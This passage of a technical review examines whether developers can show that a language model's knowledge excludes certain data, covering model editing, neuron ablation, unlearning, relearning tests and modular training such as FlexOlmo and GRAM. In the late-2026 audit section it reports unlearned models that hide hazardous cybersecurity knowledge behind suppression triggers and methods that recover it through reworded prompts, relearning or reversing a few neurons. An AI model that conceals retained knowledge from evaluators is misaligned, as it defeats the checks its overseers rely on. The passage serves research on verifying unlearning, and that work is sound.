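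tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy prompt, restored activity) − p(Seattle | noisy prompt)

If restoring the activity at one word and a few neighbouring layers brings "Seattle" back, that activity carried information about the fact.

On average, the largest effects appeared in early to middle layers, so ROME edits a layer in that range. It adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to one weight matrix, like a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

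Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

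Edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. This also means that an editor can override a fact by changing a layer where tracing shows no sign of it. The researchers tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, and tracing results were related to success in only one, which they had designed to mirror the tracing procedure. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the old fact was stored in the edited layer, or that it has been removed.

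### Languages separate more cleanly than subjects

An isolation claim usually concerns far more than one fact. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for sets of neurons that serve one kind of text and that a developer could switch off without harming the model's performance on other kinds. They tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. One experiment compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other compared English-language exam questions from four subject groups: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

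For each neuron n and kind of text d, the researchers measured the average size of the activation, M(d, n), and calculated the neuron's share:

share(d, n) = M(d, n) / sum of M(d′, n) over all four kinds of text d′

If a neuron averages 6 on Chinese and 1, 1 and 2 on the other three, its Chinese share is 0.6. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. The researchers set aside the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those harms everything. For each kind of text, they then took the 2% of neurons with the highest shares and set their activations to zero at every token, a form of ablation. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons chosen at random:

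damage(d′ → d) = loss on d without the neurons of d′ − loss on d without random neurons

Loss is the average of −ln p per token. With four kinds of text, the results form a four-by-four grid, which the researchers call a damage matrix. If the neurons are separable, the diagonal entries (where d′ = d) are large and the rest are close to zero.

| Model | Neurons with a share above 0.60 | Average damage to the same kind of text | Average damage to other kinds |
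|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

Ablating Mistral's Chinese neurons raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58, which made the correct next token about 5,300 times less probable on average. The same ablation raised the loss on English by 0.013, which made the correct token about 1% less probable. Most of the damage to the model's Chinese came from 2,293 neurons, half a percent of the total.

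By contrast, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60 for any subject. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could identify the subject of a question more than 85% of the time, so the activations contained information about the subject even though no set of neurons was devoted to it.

Ablating a subject's top 2% of neurons cut accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points more than random ablation did, and cut accuracy on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call the damage matrices for subjects flat. They say that the drop on the target subject was never more than 2.4 times the drop on the others, but their averages imply a ratio of at least 3.9 for one model. For languages, the ratio ranged from 37 to 595. A developer who ablated the biomedical neurons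 would remove part of the model's biomedical knowledge and a fair amount of its other knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues propose that a model develops separable neurons only where its training data was already separate at the level of tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, so an update on Chinese text leaves most of the weights used for English unchanged. Questions about cell biology and differential equations share grammar and much of their vocabulary, so their gradients change the same weights. This agrees with the earlier finding that new facts mostly disturb old facts with similar names. But the researchers did not train any models on differently divided data, so they have not tested the explanation directly. They also measured loss on running text for languages and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. Selecting neurons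 by their effect on the answer, instead of by how active they are, might reveal structure that this method missed.

Even the well-separated sets of neurons affected other abilities. Ablating the code neurons lowered the models' scores on school maths problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random ablation did. The maths test had only 150 questions and was noisy (Qwen scored higher with random neurons switched off than with none), but a drop of that size in all three models is unlikely to be chance. Removing a model's knowledge of code would probably also make it worse at arithmetic.

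The medical vendor needs a finer division than any of these. Its approved and excluded data both include English text about diabetes, and the tokens don't show which passages it has licensed. If biology does not separate from physics, licensed biology is very unlikely to separate from unlicensed biology. A developer who promised that no Chinese text affects a model's answers would have a better chance.

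### Single neurons are easier to read than expected

In 2026, several groups challenged the view, held by many researchers for years, that single neurons were too muddled to study because each one mixed unrelated concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a model's workings can be described about as concisely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, the separately trained tools that researchers had built to untangle those neurons. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far weak activations matter.

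In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples shows why even a neuron with a clear function can be hard to remove. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who deleted it to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken an answer about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

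The number of neurons a model needs for each token also grows with the model's size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters for any one token. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. An auditor accounting for everything behind an answer would therefore have more to check in a larger model, even if every neuron were easy to interpret.

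An auditor would need a nearly complete account of a model's mechanisms to certify from its internals that no excluded knowledge remains. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such an account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and acknowledged that a full account has proven difficult. Understanding neurons better may help an auditor find excluded knowledge that is still there, but failing to find any is much weaker evidence that none remains.

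### Training a model to forget

A developer can use unlearning without first locating the knowledge. They collect a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Further training then worsens the model's performance on the forget set while holding it steady on the retain set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) compares three objectives that represent the main approaches.

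Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, so that each update makes the forget set less probable. The loss has no upper limit, and a long enough run would wreck the model. Developers therefore usually combine it with normal training on the retain set, by minimising

−L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

where L is the usual prediction loss, θ is the weights, and λ sets how strongly to protect the retain set.

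Entropy maximisation aims for uncertainty. It minimises

L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ)

where L_uniform measures how far the model's probabilities on the forget set are from giving every possible token the same chance. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each should have a probability of 0.00001. This makes the output useless to someone seeking the forgotten information, but it doesn't imitate a model that never had it. A model that had never met a particular drug would still guess a dose in milligrams.

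Representation misdirection, or RMU, changes the network's internal activity instead of its output:

‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + λ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h is the activity at a chosen layer, h₀ is that activity before unlearning, u is a random direction and c is its length. The left-hand term pushes the activity on forbidden text towards something meaningless, and the right-hand term keeps the activity on permitted text where it was.

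Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model's weights alone and correct its output as it writes. They fine-tune one small model, p, on data to forget and another, q, on data to retain. If P is the large model, the corrected probability of each token is proportional to

P(token) × [q(token) / p(token)]^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. Take the earlier question about the date of the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. The large model gives "2021" a probability of 0.8 and "2020" a probability of 0.2. The small model trained on later text gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the one trained on earlier text gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, the products are about 0.09 for "2021" and 1.8 for "2020", so the corrected probability of "2020" is about 95%.

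Merchant and Levy used two Gemma models with 4 billion weights each to correct one with 27 billion. The larger model then named memorised company takeovers significantly less often, and its score on a test of general knowledge barely fell. On a benchmark of unlearned news articles, the method matched or beat earlier ones, even when the small models were just tables that predict each token from the previous two.

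The correction is sensitive to format. If the large model writes "1." and then a company's name, but a small model predicts a stock-market symbol there, the ratio q/p mostly reflects the difference in layout. Two models of this size would add about 30% to the computation for each answer, by the researchers' formula. The large model still has all its original knowledge, so the method can only support a claim about a service that keeps the weights private. Both small models also began as ordinary pretrained Gemma models, so each has pretrained knowledge of its own, and the method relies on the knowledge they share cancelling out in the ratio.

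### The relearning test

A model that fails questions about the forget set may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped producing it. Probing the model's activations does not conclusively show which happened either. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes perform poorly on RMU models even though users can still extract the supposedly missing answers from them.

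The relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further on related data and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. It needs a control model that never had the knowledge, because a model that answers correctly after 100 steps may have learned the answers from scratch during those steps. If the unlearned model answers correctly much sooner than the control, some of the knowledge was still in its weights.

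Deeb and Roger avoided reteaching the answers by testing on different facts from those used in the training. They began with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the weights would show no predictable difference had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity is no help in guessing the other. This is close to the counterfactual reading, but it applies to one fact and to the weights themselves instead of the outputs.

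To estimate whether any information remained, they assembled facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all of them and divided them at random into a set T of 628 questions and a set V of 157. They then retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Since T gives no clue to the answers in V, any improvement on V must come from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

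recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The researchers tried gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on false answers, and accepted only versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other tasks. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, including on the dates, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Retraining still brought back most of the dates when the researchers pushed RMU so far that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

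The result was different for invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for random names and then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing among four options would give at least 25%, so the test recovered little beyond chance. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining on T, which confirms that T did not reveal the answers in V. This is only one artificial dataset, but it suggests that developers can remove facts added in fine-tuning more easily than facts from pretraining. Unlearning benchmarks that use planted facts may therefore overstate how well a method works on pretrained knowledge, which is what the medical vendor would have to remove.

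A low recovery rate does not prove that the information is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might expose only the facts in T. The researchers tried to build such a case by making a model suppress some people's birthdays while still giving others'. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the test detected the hidden information in this example. The test cannot be used for skills such as programming, because training on one programming problem helps with others.

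### Matching outputs and starting from new weights

Lee and colleagues tested unlearning with the help of a model trained without the data to be removed, an advantage no developer would have in practice. They trained a small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an identical one on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages. The two models' outputs became almost the same, so the bilingual model came very close to the retraining standard on those texts.

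With a little further training on Korean, the model that had previously learned Korean regained it much faster than the English-only model could learn it. The same was true of models that had learned multiplication and division. A model can therefore produce almost exactly the outputs that the counterfactual reading requires and still have the excluded knowledge in its weights. This should matter to a customer who receives the weights and can fine-tune them, though it might not matter to one who only sends prompts.

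The same experiment suggested a remedy. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the English-only model's outputs (a process called distillation), was about as slow to pick up Korean as the English-only model. In practice, a developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a model with random weights. The new models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. For example, the unlearning method RMU left one arithmetic model with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep.

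This agrees with experiments on subliminal learning, in which hidden traits passed most readily between models with the same base. A student with random weights shares no base with its teacher, so it mainly learns what is visible in the teacher's outputs.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

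θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model, β is its scale, and α sets the degree of damage. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it is completely random. The student is then trained to copy the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the material to keep, or until it has been through the pretraining data once. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but took more computing to repair. At the strongest settings, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

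Those results come from small models with sharply defined targets. With Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, the method still slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used text equal in size to only 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining corpus. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show how well a longer run would work.

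If the same proportions held for the medical vendor's model, distillation would take 34 to 46 years on a single chip, compared with 57 for the original pretraining. It would also not make the vendor's claim true. The text for distillation would normally come from the pretraining corpus, and the teacher would have learned from all of that corpus, so the new weights would still derive from the excluded data.

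### Audits in late 2026

Recent audits mostly support Deeb and Roger's conclusion but also show that methods fail in different ways. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

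凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test, in which the model picks A, B, C or D. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. A test based only on the letters would have passed models that could still recognise the answers.

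The report describes two ways the models suppressed what they had learned. In some, cybersecurity text acted as a trigger that disrupted the network's calculations. In others, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be suppressed near the output. In several models, reversing the changes to a few neurons restored some suppressed answers. The methods that looked best on the ordinary test seemed to rely on the trigger. The other nine models did not rank the right answer first on most of those questions, so they may have lost more of the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form that this comparison doesn't detect.

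A verifier with only query access can sometimes reach the same conclusion. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled Microsoft Research study of models that appeared on standard tests to have forgotten certain information. The results changed when the researchers reworded the questions and chose their prompts strategically. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), they recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. The typical rate was presumably lower, but this maximum is high enough that a verifier should not rely on one fixed set of questions.

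### If the vendor's model passed an unlearning benchmark

Suppose the medical vendor unlearned a large collection of web pages about drugs, and the model then scored no better than chance on questions about them. The result would have no bearing on provenance, because the base model's developer had already trained it on those pages. The unlearning would itself be another training run on excluded data, since those pages make up the forget set.

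For the same reason, unlearning is hard to reconcile with the attribution reading. Unlearning uses the forget set to change the model's answers. If the vendor trained the model to answer a question about warfarin with nonsense, the excluded pages have had a large and direct influence on that answer. A benchmark score does not measure this influence.

The result would slightly support the counterfactual reading if the vendor also showed that the model's probabilities were close to those of a model trained without the pages. Low accuracy doesn't show this, because entropy maximisation lowers accuracy by producing outputs that no normally trained model would give, and a model trained only on the licensed articles might still answer some of the questions correctly.

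These methods give the most support to the content reading of the claim. A verifier could reasonably conclude that the model is unlikely to state the tested facts when asked for them in the tested form. Reworded questions, comparisons of the answers' probabilities, and a relearning test with a proper control would each extend that conclusion. The relearning test matters most if customers receive the weights.

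The vendor would also struggle to write a suitable forget set, because it wants to remove everything medical that the base model learned from the web but keep everything in the licensed articles, and the two overlap. In the earlier grapefruit example, unlearning the forum post would probably also remove the fact in the licensed article. The retain set would have to include general English text to keep the model fluent, and most of that text is also excluded data.

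Unlearning suits a smaller target that someone can list in full, such as one author's books or one bank's files. For the bank's files, retraining the adapter is usually simpler. If the developer kept the original base model, it can discard the adapter trained on those files and train a new one without them. This run is short and meets the retraining standard for those files exactly.

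## Separating data by module during training

A developer that expects to remove data later can keep that data separate during training, as in the example of the bank whose files have their own adapter. Several designs extend this idea by giving each dataset its own part of the network, called a module, which the developer can switch off or delete.

What the deletion proves depends on how the developer trained the weights that stay:

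- Separation is exact if no update to those weights depended on the excluded data. No excluded document ever changed them, and no module that had learned from excluded documents was active when they changed.
- Separation is approximate if some of those updates did depend on the excluded data.

If separation is exact, deleting the module leaves a model that the developer could have trained without the data, so it meets the retraining standard for that dataset. *ERASER* (2023) defines exact unlearning by the same criterion. A verifier with the training record can confirm exact separation without testing the model. If separation is approximate, the verifier has to measure how much knowledge remains after deletion, and each measurement covers only the knowledge it tests for.

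### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known exact method in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They called it SISA, for its four steps:

1. Sharded: the developer divides the data into shards, with each document in exactly one.
2. Isolated: it trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Sliced: it divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a copy of the model before each addition.
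4. Aggregated: it combines the models' answers, for example by a vote.

To delete a document, the developer retrains one model from the copy saved before that document's slice was added. With 20 equal shards, this repeats at most about a twentieth of the training.

If the developer assigns documents to shards at random, one bank's files will probably end up in all 20 shards, and removing them means retraining everything. An isolation claim requires a separate shard for each owner. The developer can then remove an owner's data by deleting the model trained on that shard, with no retraining.

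The main drawback is lower quality, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA handles simple tasks without losing accuracy but needs help, such as transfer learning, on complex ones. Transfer learning usually means starting every shard's model from the same pretrained base, so the guarantee does not cover the base model's training data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) adds that sharding can make language models less fair, though a later variant is designed to correct this.

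### Adapters on a frozen core

To use less compute, a developer can train one shared core, freeze it, and add a separate adapter for each dataset. *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the same approach to exact unlearning, in which the developer splits the fine-tuning data into shards and retrains only the adapters trained on data that must be removed.

Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) designed SecureLLM for organisations whose staff have different permissions. Each store of confidential data, or silo, has its own adapter, and the system loads only the adapters for silos that the user may read. Ten adapters are enough to serve all 1,023 possible combinations of ten silos. This design guarantees that the model's answers don't draw on anything learned from a forbidden silo, including the broad patterns that differential privacy would let through.

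Combining adapters is the difficult part. The researchers tested models that turn questions into database queries. One question asked about shop managers in Texas and teachers of certain subjects, so it needed tables from two silos, and no adapter had been trained on both. Adding the adapters' weights together worked poorly. They got better results by running each adapter separately and keeping the strongest response. In one version they did this inside each layer, and in the other they scored each possible next token by the highest score any adapter gave it. Keeping the strongest response suits databases because a given table name usually belongs to only one silo. It may work less well for questions that require reasoning across silos.

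The same design doesn't help the medical vendor, because the excluded web text is in the core. To support its claim, the vendor would need a core trained only on approved data.

### FlexOlmo, step by step

An adapter may be too small to learn a large dataset well. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gave each dataset a module of about 4 billion weights, so that organisations could contribute to a shared model without handing over their documents and could withdraw later.

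FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks of neurons in each layer, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them for every token. If x is the layer's input for a token, the output is

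y = sum over the chosen experts i of softmax(r(x))ᵢ · Mᵢ(x), where r(x) = Wx

Mᵢ is expert i, and W is the router, a matrix with one row per expert. The router scores each expert by multiplying that expert's row by x, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. The layer uses only the experts with the highest scores.

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, any document can update any expert, so the experts don't correspond to datasets. *EMO* (2026) found that such models break down when restricted to a few experts, even for a narrow task. It describes how to train experts that can work in small groups, but a group good at mathematics may still have learned from documents of every kind.

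FlexOlmo's developers control which data reaches which expert:

1. They train an ordinary 7-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens of public web text, then freeze it.
2. Each data owner makes a copy of the public model's neuron blocks, which becomes its own expert. It trains a model that contains both the frozen public expert and the new one, changing only the new expert and its row of the router. In the experiments, each owner used 50 billion tokens.
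3. The owner's router row starts as the average of numerical summaries, called embeddings, of a sample of its documents. Training then adjusts it.
4. The developers put all the experts into one model and stack their router rows. Each new expert had competed only with the public one, so the developers subtract a small amount from its score to keep it from being chosen too often.
5. If an owner withdraws, they delete its expert and its row.

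Training each new expert alongside the frozen public expert keeps the new experts compatible with one another, even though they are never trained together. In a version with four datasets, training without the frozen public expert lowered the average test score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The full model has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. These stood in for closed datasets. The model has 37 billion weights and uses four experts for each token. Its average score over 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. (The paper's headline figure is a 41% relative improvement, but these averages imply 24%.)

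In the four-dataset version, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, modestly below the 51.5 of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together with twice the computing. With the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. Deleting the news expert from the full FlexOlmo model made it worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

### What FlexOlmo keeps after an owner leaves

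The attention blocks and the public expert stay frozen while the owners train, so no closed dataset can change them. But they contain whatever the model learned from the public web text. The researchers created the news dataset by running a classifier over a web corpus and moving the articles it found out of the public part. Any article the classifier missed stayed there, as did every forum post or encyclopaedia entry that reported the same events. Deleting the news expert therefore removes the effect of the news dataset, but the model can still output information about those events that it learned from the public text.

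Each owner's row in the router depends only on that owner's data and the frozen public model, so deleting the row completely removes the data's influence on the router. While the owner is still taking part, however, the row can reveal information about its private documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that FlexOlmo exposes the average embedding of these documents, and proposes mixing in public documents to obscure it. This is slightly overstated, because FlexOlmo starts the row at that average and then adjusts it during training. The adjusted row probably still indicates what the documents are about.

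The guarantee is weaker if the developers take an optional last step after merging, which is to tune all the router rows together on public text. Each owner helps choose this text by training a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, so the private data affects which documents the developers use. The private experts also affect the output that the tuning tries to improve. If an owner leaves after this step, the remaining rows still depend slightly on its data. Shi and colleagues present deleting a module as a guarantee that its data is completely gone, but this is strictly true only without the shared tuning.

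Skipping router tuning lowers performance only slightly, since the full model scored 51.3 without it. A developer could also tune the router but keep a copy of its earlier rows, then repeat the tuning without any owner who leaves.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone could extract an owner's documents from the shared weights. They gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations per document. The expert trained on those documents, used alone, produced at least one close match to the original text for 1.6% of them. The rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with this expert included and 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on the mathematics dataset. Some documents are evidently predictable enough for a model to complete without having trained on them. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the expert with differential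 privacy.

### Controlling where a model learns

Exact separation depends on sorting the data correctly before training. If some virology papers are unlabeled, the developer will train the core on them, and deleting the virology module will not remove what the core learned from them. Several newer methods provide only approximate separation but handle missing labels better. They also train the core and the modules in a single run.

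Cloud and colleagues introduced the basic technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, a document's gradient can update every weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers, usually 0 or 1, that depend on the document's label. A zero blocks the update along one path through the network without changing the model's output for that document. The developer adds or reserves some weights for the target subject, directs that subject's updates to them, and deletes those weights after training.

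Some related methods use much smaller modules. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives each repeated passage its own neurons, which are active during training only when that passage appears. A model normally predicts repeated passages far better than similar unseen text, and dropping these neurons closed over half of that gap. A substantial part of the memorised text may therefore have remained in the shared weights. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan apply a similar method to individual sources in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), with shared neurons and a separate set for each source.

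### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published a stricter version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the subject to be removed. The training program then treats documents in one of three ways:

| Document | Are the reserved weights active? | Which weights does it update? |
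|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Yes | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other material | No | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | Yes | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The last row shows why separation is only approximate. An unlabelled biology article can update the ordinary weights directly. Even an unlabelled article on medieval history can add some information about biology to the ordinary weights, because its gradient depends on what the whole network computes, including the reserved weights. The ordinary weights could therefore depend on the labelled biology articles even if every label were correct.

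The effect on what the model learns was small in the researchers' tests. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, then measured leakage by comparison with ordinary models trained on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish:

leakage rate = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

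When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the unlabelled text came to 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage rate of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage rate of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The leakage rate after ablation fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest was tiny by current standards.

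Cloud and colleagues had suggested an explanation: once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish also tends to update those weights. They called this absorption. Shilov and colleagues found supporting evidence in the gradients. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than English text did. The ordinary weights responded almost equally to both languages, so the size of the gradients doesn't fully explain the result.

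Languages are an easy case, as the ablation experiments on ordinary models also showed. The researchers therefore tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared this masked model with one trained without articles labelled as biology, and with another trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model. This is plausible because many articles outside the biology category contain some biology. The method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%.

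The masked model also did well in a relearning test, needing 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model's biology performance. The more strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the less strictly filtered one 85 million, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU only 13 million.

### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once, using a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). A developer could train one model and give a virologist access to the virology module while switching it off for everyone else.

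Each layer has a large core block of neurons and a smaller module for each special subject. The output is

h_out = sum over i from 1 to N of mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Unlike FlexOlmo, GRAM has no router, and the developer decides which modules are on.

Three settings control the training. Two of them are probabilities, and the other is a sampling rate:

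- Auxiliary spread, p_as, is the probability that a batch of special-subject text updates the core as well as its own module.
- Core robustness, p_cr, is the probability that the program switches on a randomly chosen module during a batch of general text. This helps the core work equally well with modules on or off.
- The auxiliary factor, p_af, sets how often the program samples each special subject. A value of 3 means three times the normal rate.

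The researchers measure results by comparison with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. For each subject, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss during training. If s(ℓ) is the training step at which that curve reaches loss ℓ, then

compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps. If another model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose. In practice, even a model that has never trained on a subject scores well above 0, because training on English and general science helps it predict papers on that subject.

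A small experiment with children's stories illustrates this. The researchers treated four story topics as special subjects. The table gives the average compute ratios, and its last column is for models given a short relearning test on the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with a separate model for each combination | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
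| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a frozen core | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning by entropy maximisation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models never trained on the removed topics but still scored 0.78 on them. GRAM's score of 0.77 probably reflects a slightly weaker core, since GRAM can't contain less information about those topics than models that never trained on them. A weaker core would also help to explain the low scores for adapters.

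One prompt described a boy who hears a strange whirring outside before dawn. The baseline continued with a spaceship and a green alien. With the alien module off, GRAM wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

### Four specialist domains and larger models

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The core data consisted of about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and general scientific papers. The four special subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general papers were converted to text in the same way as the specialist ones, so a model couldn't do better on virology merely by learning how papers are laid out.

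GRAM and filtering had similar scores on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs, one for a model with no special subject and one for each of the four special subjects. GRAM needed one run, which used as much computing as the baseline and a fifth as much as the five filtering runs combined.

The relearning test represents an attacker with limited data. It used 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while unlearning lost most of its effect. Roland and colleagues expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

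Adapters on a frozen core performed about as well as GRAM when only one was active. Turning on all four adapters made the results worse, but GRAM's modules worked well together, even though the researchers never trained GRAM with all of them on. Five training runs with filtering give five combinations of subjects, while one GRAM run gives all 16.

The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. With both filtering and GRAM, scores on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while scores on general text stayed close to the baseline. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on specialist papers mainly by learning English, which general text also teaches. Larger models gain more from the specialist facts, so they lose more when those facts are missing.

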